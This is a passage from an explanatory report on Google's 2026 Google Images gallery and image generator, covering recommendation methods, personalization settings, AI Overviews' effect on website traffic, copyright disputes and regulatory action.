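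The 2018 changes were less visible but may have had a larger effect on which pictures people found. Edwards (2018) wrote in *Making visual content more useful in Search* that over the previous year Google had rebuilt its ranking to give more weight to a web page's authority, how recently its site had been updated, and whether the picture was central to the page. A search for shelving ideas became more likely to lead to a site about home projects. Google also put page titles under the pictures on desktop, eight years after removing the text there.

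Schwartz's claim about the homepage is convincing. Sweezy's broader claim is doubtful because the 2010 redesign changed almost every image search, while the 2026 gallery affects only people who start at the Google Images homepage. Many people instead search on Google's main page and then click "Images".

### Keen and the Images tab

Google had already tried a similar product, Keen, which it released in June 2020 through Area 120, its workshop for experimental projects. Users created a "keen" about a subject such as baking or birdwatching and saved links and pictures to it. Keen then used Google Search and machine learning to find related material. In *Want to share your passion with the world?*, Adams (2020) compared the saved items to seeds and promised that the recommendations would improve as people saved more. Users could keep their collections private or publish them for others to follow.

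When Keen launched, 9to5Google pointed out that it overlapped with Collections, which could already save links and images from the web and offered recommendations. Abner Li reported in *Google Area 120 shutting down Pinterest-esque ‘Keen’ that used ML recommendations* that Keen received its last major update in December 2021 and closed on 24 March 2024. Google had shut down most of Area 120 in January 2023, so Keen's closure isn't clear evidence that people disliked the idea. But the app never gained much of an audience, according to SlashGear's *Google Graveyard*.

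The next attempt was an Images tab in the existing Google app. Collada (2025) announced it for users in the United States on 12 November 2025, in *We’re introducing a new way to explore and organize images*. The tab has an endless feed, and each picture shows which website or social app it came from, according to 9to5Google's *Google app rolling out Images tab on Android, iOS* (2025). Tapping a picture opens it full screen with similar pictures below. Adams said Keen, by contrast, was not meant as a place "to spend endless hours browsing".

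The test version of the tab asked new users to choose at least three topics, such as fashion, travel or home decor. Android Authority reported that Google then built each feed from publicly available images in Search. Users can hide pictures they dislike, according to Android Authority's *Google app's Pinterest-like 'Images' feed is now available to everyone* (2025).

A year later, Google was working on a more direct control. Rao and AssembleDebug found an unreleased option in the app called "Tune your feed", which lets users describe what they want to see in ordinary language. When they asked for pictures from their own publication, it rejected the request and offered general pictures of technology and Android instead. Though this was only one test, it suggests that Google may let people choose subjects but not websites. Another unreleased button opens AI Mode with a collection attached,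 so the user can ask about its pictures. Google may never release either feature, and neither has appeared in reports about the desktop gallery.

### How close it is to Pinterest

Several journalists compared the gallery to Pinterest, which Google's announcement doesn't mention. The comparison works well for browsing and saving, but less well for Pinterest's social features.

| Feature | Pinterest | Google Images gallery |
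|---|---|---|
| Personalized pictures before a search | Yes | Yes |
| Saving pictures in groups | Boards | Collections, shown as tabs |
| Where the pictures come from | Pictures that users upload or save from the web | Pictures from across the web |
| Following other people | Yes | Not announced |
| Limiting AI-generated pictures | Settings introduced in October 2025 | Not announced |

Pinterest users can follow a stranger's board, such as one about small gardens. Keen had a similar feature, but Google's announcement of the gallery describes only the user's own collections.

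Pinterest also uses the boards to understand its pictures. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) describes PinSage, a recommendation system that combines what a picture contains with information about the other pictures people have saved alongside it. A round woven rug can look much like a straw hat seen from above, but people seldom save the two to the same board, so the system can learn to tell them apart. Google could learn from Collections in the same way, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does. It has other evidence about a picture, including the text of the page where it appears.

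### How a gallery like this can choose pictures

Google has not disclosed how the gallery works. Published research describes a common method, though, and Google has most of the necessary parts.

The first part is a numerical description of every picture. Edwards wrote that by 2018 Google was already using the pixels of the pictures in its index to model hundreds of millions of concepts. A photograph of a tiger might produce "feline", "animal" and "big cat". A recommendation system can turn such information into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. Similar pictures get similar vectors.

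The system also needs a vector for the user, which it can calculate from the pictures they have saved or clicked. It then looks for pictures whose vectors are close to the user's. Comparing the user's vector with billions of others one by one would take too long, so large services use an index that quickly finds most of the close matches.

A second, slower model usually ranks those matches. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes this arrangement at Google's YouTube. One neural network narrows millions of videos to hundreds, and another ranks those using more information about each video and the user. For an image gallery, the ranking model could estimate how likely the user is to save a picture and consider the picture's quality and age.

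Here is a small example with vectors of only two numbers, one for kitchens and one for hiking. Real vectors often have hundreds, and their numbers seldom have such clear meanings. Suppose a user who saves pictures of both subjects, but more of kitchens, has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A picture of a cabin kitchen with a mountain view has the vector (0.96, 0.28). To measure their similarity, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

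0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94

A score of 1 is a perfect match. An oak kitchen with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.80, and a mountain trail with the vector (0, 1) scores 0.60. If the system ranked by similarity alone, the two kitchens would come first. With thousands of pictures to choose from, kitchens could fill the whole first screen.

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed a simple remedy for a similar problem in document search, in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. After choosing the first item, the system gives each remaining one a new score:

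λ × similarity to the user − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to anything already chosen

The company sets λ between 0 and 1. A lower value produces more variety. With λ at 0.7, the scores for second place are:

| Picture | Similarity to the user | Similarity to the cabin kitchen | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin kitchen | 0.94 | – | Already in first place |
| Oak kitchen | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
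| Mountain trail | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The trail now scores higher than the oak kitchen, because the user has already been offered something very similar to the kitchen. With λ at 0.9, the oak kitchen would stay ahead, by 0.62 to 0.51. The value of λ, which users never see, can therefore affect whether someone with two hobbies sees both of them near the top.

The example also shows a weakness of giving each user only one vector. The cabin kitchen came first because it lies between the user's two interests, but someone who likes kitchens and hiking may have no interest in cabins. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes Pinterest's solution. The system sorts the pictures a person has used into clusters and picks one picture to represent each. In the example, it would search for kitchens and trails separately, and the best matches would be the oak kitchen and the mountain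 trail.

Collections could give Google such clusters, since the user has already sorted the pictures. Someone with a tab for a kitchen remodel and another for hiking spots has marked these as separate interests. Kellett says only that the tabs make it easy to continue exploring, so it's unclear whether saving a picture also changes the main gallery.

### The data Google can use

Google's documentation gives a fairly detailed list of what it may use for recommendations in Search, though it doesn't mention the gallery by name. Since Google Images is part of Search, the same rules very likely apply. The relevant setting is called Personalized Recommendations. When it is on, Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* allows for the use of:

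- profile information, such as age, gender, and home and work addresses
- likes, preferences and saved items
- activity on Google's sites and apps, including the general places where it happened
- data from outside services that the user has linked to the account

A second setting, Search Services History, controls whether Google saves what people do in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. The history can include searches, results the user viewed, places they looked up, ads they clicked and pictures they uploaded to Lens or AI Mode, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. A person who photographs a lamp with Lens might therefore find lamps in the gallery. If people share a device, the history may also include someone else's activity, so one person's gallery could show pictures based on another person's interests.

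Both settings were introduced in 2026. Before that, people controlled this data through Web & App Activity, which covered many Google services at once, and a separate setting for personalized search. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains how old choices carry over. If the old settings were both on or both off, the new ones start the same way. Someone who had let Google keep a history but had turned off personalized search has only the new history setting on.

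The main benefit of the change is that people can now keep a record of their searches without getting recommendations based on it. They can do this for Search without changing the settings for other Google services.

The change also added a "Save media" option, which lets Google save images, files, audio and video from a person's use of Search. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), citing Google's email to users, reported that the option was on by default for people who had Web & App Activity on. Screenshots of the new settings were circulating by early June, about five weeks before Google announced the gallery. Google may use the saved history to make recommendations and to train its generative AI models. It disconnects the data from the user's account before training, keeps it for up to four years, and asks permission before showing saved media to human reviewers for this purpose.

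### How to limit personalization or delete the history

To turn off recommendations, the user opens their Google Account, selects "Data & privacy" and then "Personalization settings", and switches off Personalized Recommendations in Search services. Google can still use their current location, language and recent searches. Saved items continue to appear, so the Collections tabs should stay in place. Google doesn't explain whether the gallery would then disappear or show everyone much the same pictures.

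Turning off recommendations doesn't delete any saved activity. Users can delete it in My Google Activity, under Search Services History, where they can also have Google delete it automatically after a chosen period or stop saving new activity. Google can continue to use old history that is left in place, so a user who wants a fresh start can choose "Turn off and delete activity". Personalized advertising has its own switch in My Ad Center.

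Signing out should bring back the plain search page, since Google requires an account for the gallery. But Google may still customize Search results for signed-out users based on activity in the same browser, unless they turn that off separately or use a private window.

### What personalized feeds do to the range of pictures people see

A gallery that shows people what they already like could gradually narrow what they see. If someone saves three pictures of white kitchens, the system may show more white kitchens, leaving the person little else to save. The best experiments on this effect used other media, so they give only a rough idea of how it would work with pictures.

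*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized experiment on Spotify. One group received podcast recommendations based on the music each person had listened to. The control group received podcasts that were popular with people similar to them in age and other characteristics. Personalization increased the number of podcast streams by 28.90%, but reduced the variety in what the average person listened to by 11.51%. Across all users, variety rose by 5.96%.

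These last two results are compatible. If everyone gets the same popular podcasts, each person may hear about several subjects, but they all hear about the same ones. With personalization, one person gets mostly sport and another mostly history. In Google Images, the same effect would give each user less variety but increase variety across the country. That could suit someone planning a kitchen but would be less useful to someone hoping for new ideas.

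People who follow recommendations don't always get a narrower range than people who don't. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) tracked users of the film recommendation site MovieLens over time and used descriptive tags to measure how similar their films were. Recommendations narrowed slightly for users in general, but less for those who watched what the site recommended. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Spotify study is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it assigned people at random.

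*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest deliberately changed its systems to show a wider range of skin tones in beauty and fashion pictures. Pinterest added variety both when the system retrieved candidates and when it ranked them, because a ranking model can't promote pictures that were never retrieved. Variety increased in live tests, and measures of how useful people found the results stayed level or improved. The researchers worked for Pinterest, and skin tone is only one kind of variety, but their results suggest that a company can broaden an image feed without driving people away.

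Google hasn't published figures on the variety of pictures in its gallery. It has a commercial reason to keep the gallery varied, since people may stop visiting a page that shows them similar pictures every day. But the Spotify results suggest that if Google judges the gallery mainly by clicks and saves, it could increase both while showing each person a narrower selection.

### AI-generated pictures and advertisements

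Google has not announced labels for AI-generated pictures in the gallery or a way to exclude them. Pinterest's settings show that a company can offer that choice even if it can't identify every generated picture. The choice matters more in a gallery than in ordinary search, because someone browsing attractive bedrooms has little reason to ask whether each room exists, while someone searching for a particular hotel has some idea of what they should find. People browsing can open a picture and check it for a watermark, but few will do that for a whole page.

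Kellett's announcement doesn't mention ads in the gallery either, and there are no clear reports of any. Google does sell ads elsewhere in Google Images. Image search ads had mostly come from retailers until 2010, when Google opened them to all advertisers alongside that year's redesign.

Google has recently added more ads to image results, particularly on phones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Image Results Tests Search Ads (Not Just Shopping Ads)* (2025) describes a test of a swipeable row of ordinary search ads above the pictures. Search Engine Land's *Google expands image search ads with mobile carousel format* reports that such rows later appeared for all kinds of subjects, not only shopping. Google has also placed ads labeled "Sponsored" among the pictures, according to Search Engine Land's *Google starts showing sponsored ads in the Images tab on mobile search*.

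All of these ads appear after a search, when Google knows what the person is looking for. On the gallery page, it would have to choose ads based on the person's past activity or the pictures around each ad. Google already has the data and an ad format that fits a grid of pictures, so ads in the gallery would not be surprising.

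## What the changes mean for websites, photographers and illustrators

Google Images depends on photographers, shops and bloggers letting Google copy their pictures and show them in its results. In exchange, some of the people who see the pictures visit the sites that published them, where they might look at ads, buy a print or commission an illustration. Sites that dislike these terms can block Google, but they then lose those visitors.

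Sweezy argues that both July changes give people fewer reasons to click through to the sites that host pictures. The risk is clearest with image generation. Someone who wanted ideas for a nautical bedroom might once have looked through photographs and opened a decorating blog, but can now ask Google to draw the room. Sites still have some chance of a click, because Google shows a few real pictures from Google Images beneath the generated one, according to Android Central's *Google Images turns 25*.

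The gallery could reduce or increase visits to websites. A user can save a photograph of a kitchen to a collection and look at it ten times without opening the photographer's site. But the gallery could also show a potter's bowls, which appear far down the results for "ceramic bowl", to someone who has been saving pictures of pottery. Even if few such people click, the potter gains visitors, unless browsing the gallery replaces searches that would have brought more. Sweezy's argument is therefore much stronger for the generator than for the gallery.

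### Getty Images and the "View Image" button

Define Media Group, a search consultancy, examined 87 websites and found that visits from image search fell by 63% after an earlier redesign of Google Images, in January 2013, moved large previews into the results page. Some of the lost visits had probably been worth little, because the old design loaded the source page in the background, so a site could count a visit from someone who never looked at the page.

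Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, complained to the European Commission in April 2016. It argued that people who had already seen a large, high-quality picture had little reason to visit the source, and that the previews encouraged piracy. Getty also objected that Google had made it choose between accepting the new display and leaving image search. That choice made the dispute a matter of competition law as well as copyright, because a company with a weaker position in search would have found it harder to impose.

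Google and Getty Images announced a multi-year licensing deal in February 2018, and Getty withdrew its complaint, so the European Commission never ruled on it. Within days, Google removed the "View Image" button from its previews. The button had opened the picture file without the page that carried the photographer's credit, the licence terms and the ads. Google kept the "Visit" button, which opened the whole page. It acknowledged that it made the change partly because of the Getty settlement.

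Define Media Group later reported a 37% rise in clicks from image search on the sites it tracked. Google had removed one button, and people could still copy a picture from the preview.

In 2020 Google added a "Licensable" label, with a link to the licence terms, for pictures whose owners supply licence information. For a professional photographer, one sale through that link could be worth more than thousands of visits from people looking for free pictures. Kellett doesn't say whether the label appears in the new gallery.

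### How AI Overviews affect clicks

The best recent evidence on clicks concerns written AI Overviews. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes browsing records for the Pew Research Center. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies a single large site, Wikipedia, using its public traffic data. *New Research* (2026), from the marketing company Ahrefs, compares click-through rates.

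| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | 770 US users of Chrome on desktop, early 2026 | Randomly hid AI Overviews from some users | Overviews cut unpaid clicks to other sites by 39.8% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults, March 2025 | Compared searches with and without an overview | Users clicked a result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without |
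| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | About 500,000 Wikipedia articles, 2023–2024 | Compared English articles with their German and French versions | English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French |
| Ahrefs | 300,000 search terms, 2023 and 2025 | Compared click-through rates before and after overviews | The rate for the top result was 58% lower |

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group, the control, saw Google unchanged, and a third had to use AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have clicked more just because they knew what the researchers were testing.

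On searches that would normally show an overview, people made 0.62 clicks per search without it and 0.37 with it, according to PPC Land's report on the revised results from June 2026. The share of searches that led to no outside site was 54% without overviews and 73% with them. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is consistent with the overviews causing the difference.

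The overall loss is smaller than 39.8%, because overviews appeared on only 41% of searches. Averaged over all searches, the loss is:

0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37) ≈ 0.10 clicks per search

The control group averaged 0.53 clicks per search and would presumably have averaged about 0.63 without overviews, a loss of roughly 16%. The effect was concentrated in searches for information and in overviews at the very top of the page. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure publishers' revenue or what people did on phones.

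The Pew researchers found a similar pattern in less controlled conditions. People clicked a link cited in the overview on about 1% of visits, and they ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview, against 16% without one. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But questions that trigger an overview may be easier to answer without a click in ways these controls don't capture. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the March searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one recorded. Chapekis and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that overviews caused the difference.

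Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a method called difference-in-differences. Google made overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but not yet in Germany or France. German and French articles could therefore show roughly what would have happened to the English ones without overviews. From the months before the launch to the months after it, average search visits to English articles fell to 84.3% of their earlier level, while visits to the German versions fell to 89.2%. Dividing one by the other gives the estimated effect:

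0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945, a fall of about 5.5%

English Wikipedia's traffic fell by almost 16%, about three times the estimated effect of AI Overviews. The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without the overviews. It understates the effect on people who saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on a minority of searches.

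The Ahrefs figure is the least reliable guide to cause and effect, because much else changed in search between 2023 and 2025. According to PPC Land, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews fell by 61% for ordinary results and 68% for ads. But hiding overviews in the experiment made no clear difference to clicks on ads, so something else may have caused much of the fall in Seer's data. However, Seer's 42 clients were also a very different sample from the experiment's.

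*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that after May 2024, news publishers lost direct visits as well as visits from search. AI Overviews can't easily explain the drop in direct visits, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming them for lost traffic.

Individual losses can be far larger than these averages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%, and the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. Some sites may benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, which often cite Reddit.

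### Google's reply

Google disputes that AI features harm the web. It told reporters that Pew's original 2025 study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Liz Reid, then a vice president for Search, described clicks from AI Overviews as higher in quality, meaning that people who click are more interested in what they find. Her colleague Nick Fox said in May 2025 that "the web is thriving" from Google's point of view.

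Google also argues that people search more often when they have AI features, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* points to additional links inside AI answers, previews of the linked sites, and a feature that lets people choose sources to see more often.

The experiment tested two of these arguments, and the results gave little support to either. People with AI Overviews didn't search more often during the two weeks. When they clicked through to a site, they stayed about as long, and were about as likely to leave quickly, as people without overviews. Participants rated their searches much the same with or without AI Overviews, so it is hard to argue that users gained enough to make up for the lost clicks. Two weeks may be too short to reveal slower changes, such as people bringing new kinds of questions to Google.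 Google has far more data but hasn't published the figures that would settle the matter.

### Why the results may differ for pictures

Image search already shows people much of what they want before they click. Someone looking for a photograph of an oak kitchen can see it in the results, while someone looking for a recipe traditionally had to open a page. Picture sites may therefore have fewer visits left to lose than sites people visit to read.

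The July generator is also meant to respond only when people ask for a new image, so it should affect far fewer searches than written overviews do. Many of those people may never have planned to visit a website. If someone asks for "a corgi in a spacesuit eating ramen", the generated picture probably doesn't take a sale from a photographer. A request for "a picture of a handshake for my company newsletter" could, because stock agencies sell that kind of picture.

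When someone wants a picture of a handshake for a newsletter, websites could lose more visits to a generated image than they would to a written overview of a topic. The overview cites pages that a doubtful reader can check, but a person who likes the generated image can put it straight into the newsletter without visiting another site.

None of the four studies measured image generation or the gallery. The changes of 2013 and 2018 are closer in subject because they involved pictures, but the evidence on them is simple before-and-after comparisons by one consultancy. Those comparisons make it plausible that a redesign of Google Images can change traffic a lot, though they can't show whether the 2026 gallery will raise or lower it.

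### How a site owner could measure the effect

Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for website owners, shows how often a site appeared in Search and how many clicks it received. In the performance report, owners can choose "Image" as the search type and compare the months before and after a change.

The click-through rate can be misleading here. Suppose a site's pictures had 100,000 impressions and 2,000 clicks in June, then 150,000 impressions and 2,000 clicks in October:

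June: 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2%

October: 2,000 ÷ 150,000 ≈ 1.3%

The click-through rate fell by a third, but the site didn't lose any visits. The extra impressions may have come from people who were browsing and didn't particularly want to click. If impressions had stayed at 100,000 and clicks had fallen to 1,500, the rate would have been 1.5% instead of 1.3%, but the site would have lost 500 visits.

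Clicks can also rise or fall with the season, so a comparison group helps. Google announced the gallery only for desktop users in the United States, which lets a site owner borrow the method of the Wikipedia study. Suppose image clicks from American desktops fall from 2,000 to 1,700, while those from Canadian desktops fall from 1,000 to 950:

(1,700 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (950 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.89

American clicks fell by about 11% relative to Canadian ones. For a small site, a difference this size could easily be due to chance, and it is unclear how many Americans have the gallery. But the comparison with Canada is better evidence than the 15% fall in American clicks alone.

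Kellett doesn't explain in the announcement how Search Console counts pictures shown in the gallery. If Google left them out of the image figures, the gallery could not be the cause of the first example, and site owners would have trouble seeing its effect.

Google introduced a separate report for AI features in June 2026. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes the report, which shows a site's impressions in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to PPC Land, owners can break the impressions down by page, country, device and date, but the report doesn't list clicks. It also can't show the loss illustrators probably fear most, which is visits from people for whom Google generates a picture instead. The illustrator's page may never appear in those searches, and then there is no impression to count.

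### Copyright claims over Google's image models

Artists also say Google used their work to build an image generator that competes with them. That complaint would remain even if their traffic did not fall.

In April 2024 the photographer Jingna Zhang and the cartoonists Sarah Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink sued Google in federal court in California. They allege that it copied their pictures without permission to train Imagen, an earlier Google image model. Their evidence includes Google's research paper on Imagen, which named LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million web images and captions, as part of the training data. The artists say their work was on the list.

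Google replied that it trains its models mainly on publicly available information and that American law has long allowed new and beneficial uses of such information. This points to fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

Two rulings about books in June 2025 show how much can depend on market harm. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because the writers had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought that training a model that flooded the market with competing works could often fail the fair use test.

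Click studies might eventually provide some of that evidence. Agarwal and Sen suggest that their results could be relevant if a court considers market effects, though they don't claim to show infringement. For an image model, lost licences and commissions would be more useful evidence, but none of the studies above measured them.

The court combined the artists' case with one brought by writers. In January 2026 the plaintiffs were still seeking permission to represent a wider class of copyright owners, and the publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join. The court had not yet decided whether Google's training was fair use.

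A separate dispute concerns what the models produce. Copyright protects sufficiently distinctive characters but not general styles. A new picture of Elsa from *Frozen* can infringe Disney's copyright even if no one has drawn her in that pose before, but a crowded cartoon scene doesn't infringe just because it resembles the *Where's Waldo?* books.

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of infringement on a massive scale, both by training AI on Disney's works and by letting people generate Disney characters with tools including Nano Banana. Disney also objected to the Gemini logo on some of the pictures, saying it falsely implied Disney's approval. Google replied that the two companies had a long and mutually beneficial relationship and that it would keep talking to Disney. It also defended its use of public web data and mentioned the controls it offers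 copyright owners.

By January 2026, Google's tools had begun refusing some requests for Disney characters, Deadline reported. Refusals can reduce the number of infringing pictures, but they don't address Disney's complaint about training. They also favor companies whose characters Google knows to block, and a cartoonist with a small following would have a much harder time getting the same protection.

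Both disputes may have progressed since January 2026. A ruling on Imagen wouldn't automatically apply to Nano Banana 2 Lite, because a court might need to know what was in Lite's undisclosed training data.

### What sites can do about their pictures

Google offers several controls, each for a different use of a site's content.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Search generative AI" setting in Search Console | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles | Google can still generate a picture of the same subject |
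| Google-Extended | Tells Google not to train future Gemini models on what it collects from the site | Models that Google has already trained, and copies of the pictures on other sites |
| Noindex | Keeps content out of Google Search | The site also loses its visitors from Search |

Google began testing the first control in June 2026 with some website owners in the United Kingdom. Owners in the United States have since reported seeing it too, according to Herdl, a marketing agency. Sites are included unless their owners opt out, and a change normally takes effect within one or two days. Google promises that opting out won't lower a site's position in ordinary results.

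The setting is better suited to text than to pictures. It stops Google from using a site's pages as material for a written answer, but an image model can still draw a bedroom from what it learned in training. Google-Extended is more relevant to illustrators. It is an instruction in robots.txt, a file of rules for automated visitors to a site. It covers future Gemini models, so it should apply to the successors of today's Nano Banana models. An illustrator who posts only on a social network can't use it, because the network controls the file.

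Neither control mentions the gallery, which isn't on Google's list of generative features. A photographer who wants to appear in image search but not in the gallery seems to have no way to request that.

Opting out also has limited value when other sites stay in. If a decorating blog leaves AI Overviews, Google can write the same answer from other blogs, and people may still read no further than the overview. Links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, so a site would lose few clicks by leaving, but it would also gain few because the overview would still draw people away from the ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen therefore suggest more prominent links as well as opt-outs, and they point out that licensing deals would tend to favor publishers large enough to negotiate.

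### What regulators have required

Britain has gone furthest. On 3 June 2026 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI. The order covers the use of content to train models and as source material for AI answers. After a consultation, the CMA added fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to specific tasks. Google must also credit publishers with clear links when their content appears in AI results.

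The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, plus a further three months to let publishers exclude individual pages. A photographer could then let AI Overviews cite a page of camera advice but not use a portfolio. Google may not lower a site's ranking for opting out. According to the British Copyright Council, it must also give publishers data on how people engage with their content in AI features. This data could fill the gap left by a report that shows only impressions.

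The duties apply to AI output shown to people in the United Kingdom, as the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* explain. The duties therefore don't cover AI Overviews shown to people in the United States. The rule on credit also fits generated pictures poorly. A written answer may rely on a few pages that Google can name, but a generated picture may draw on millions of training images, with no obvious one to link to.

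Since 9 December 2025, the European Commission has been investigating whether Google broke competition rules by using publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a workable way to refuse. In September 2026 it asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Their answers matter because Google could present the opt-out as a solution, while publishers could argue that using it would hurt them too much for it to be a real choice. Getty made a similar argument about image search ten years earlier.

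French publishers have added to the pressure on Google since AI Overviews arrived in France on 22 July. In August, a press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in the overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five publisher groups submitted evidence to the Commission's investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

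In a related case, the Commission decided on 23 July 2026 that Google Search unfairly ranks the company's own services, such as flight and shopping comparisons, above those of competitors, and fined Google €460 million. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, so the decision doesn't settle whether Google may put its own generated answer above other people's pages.

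In the United States, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, made a similar argument in an antitrust lawsuit it filed in September 2025. Penske accuses Google of forcing publishers to supply material for AI answers if they want to appear in Search.
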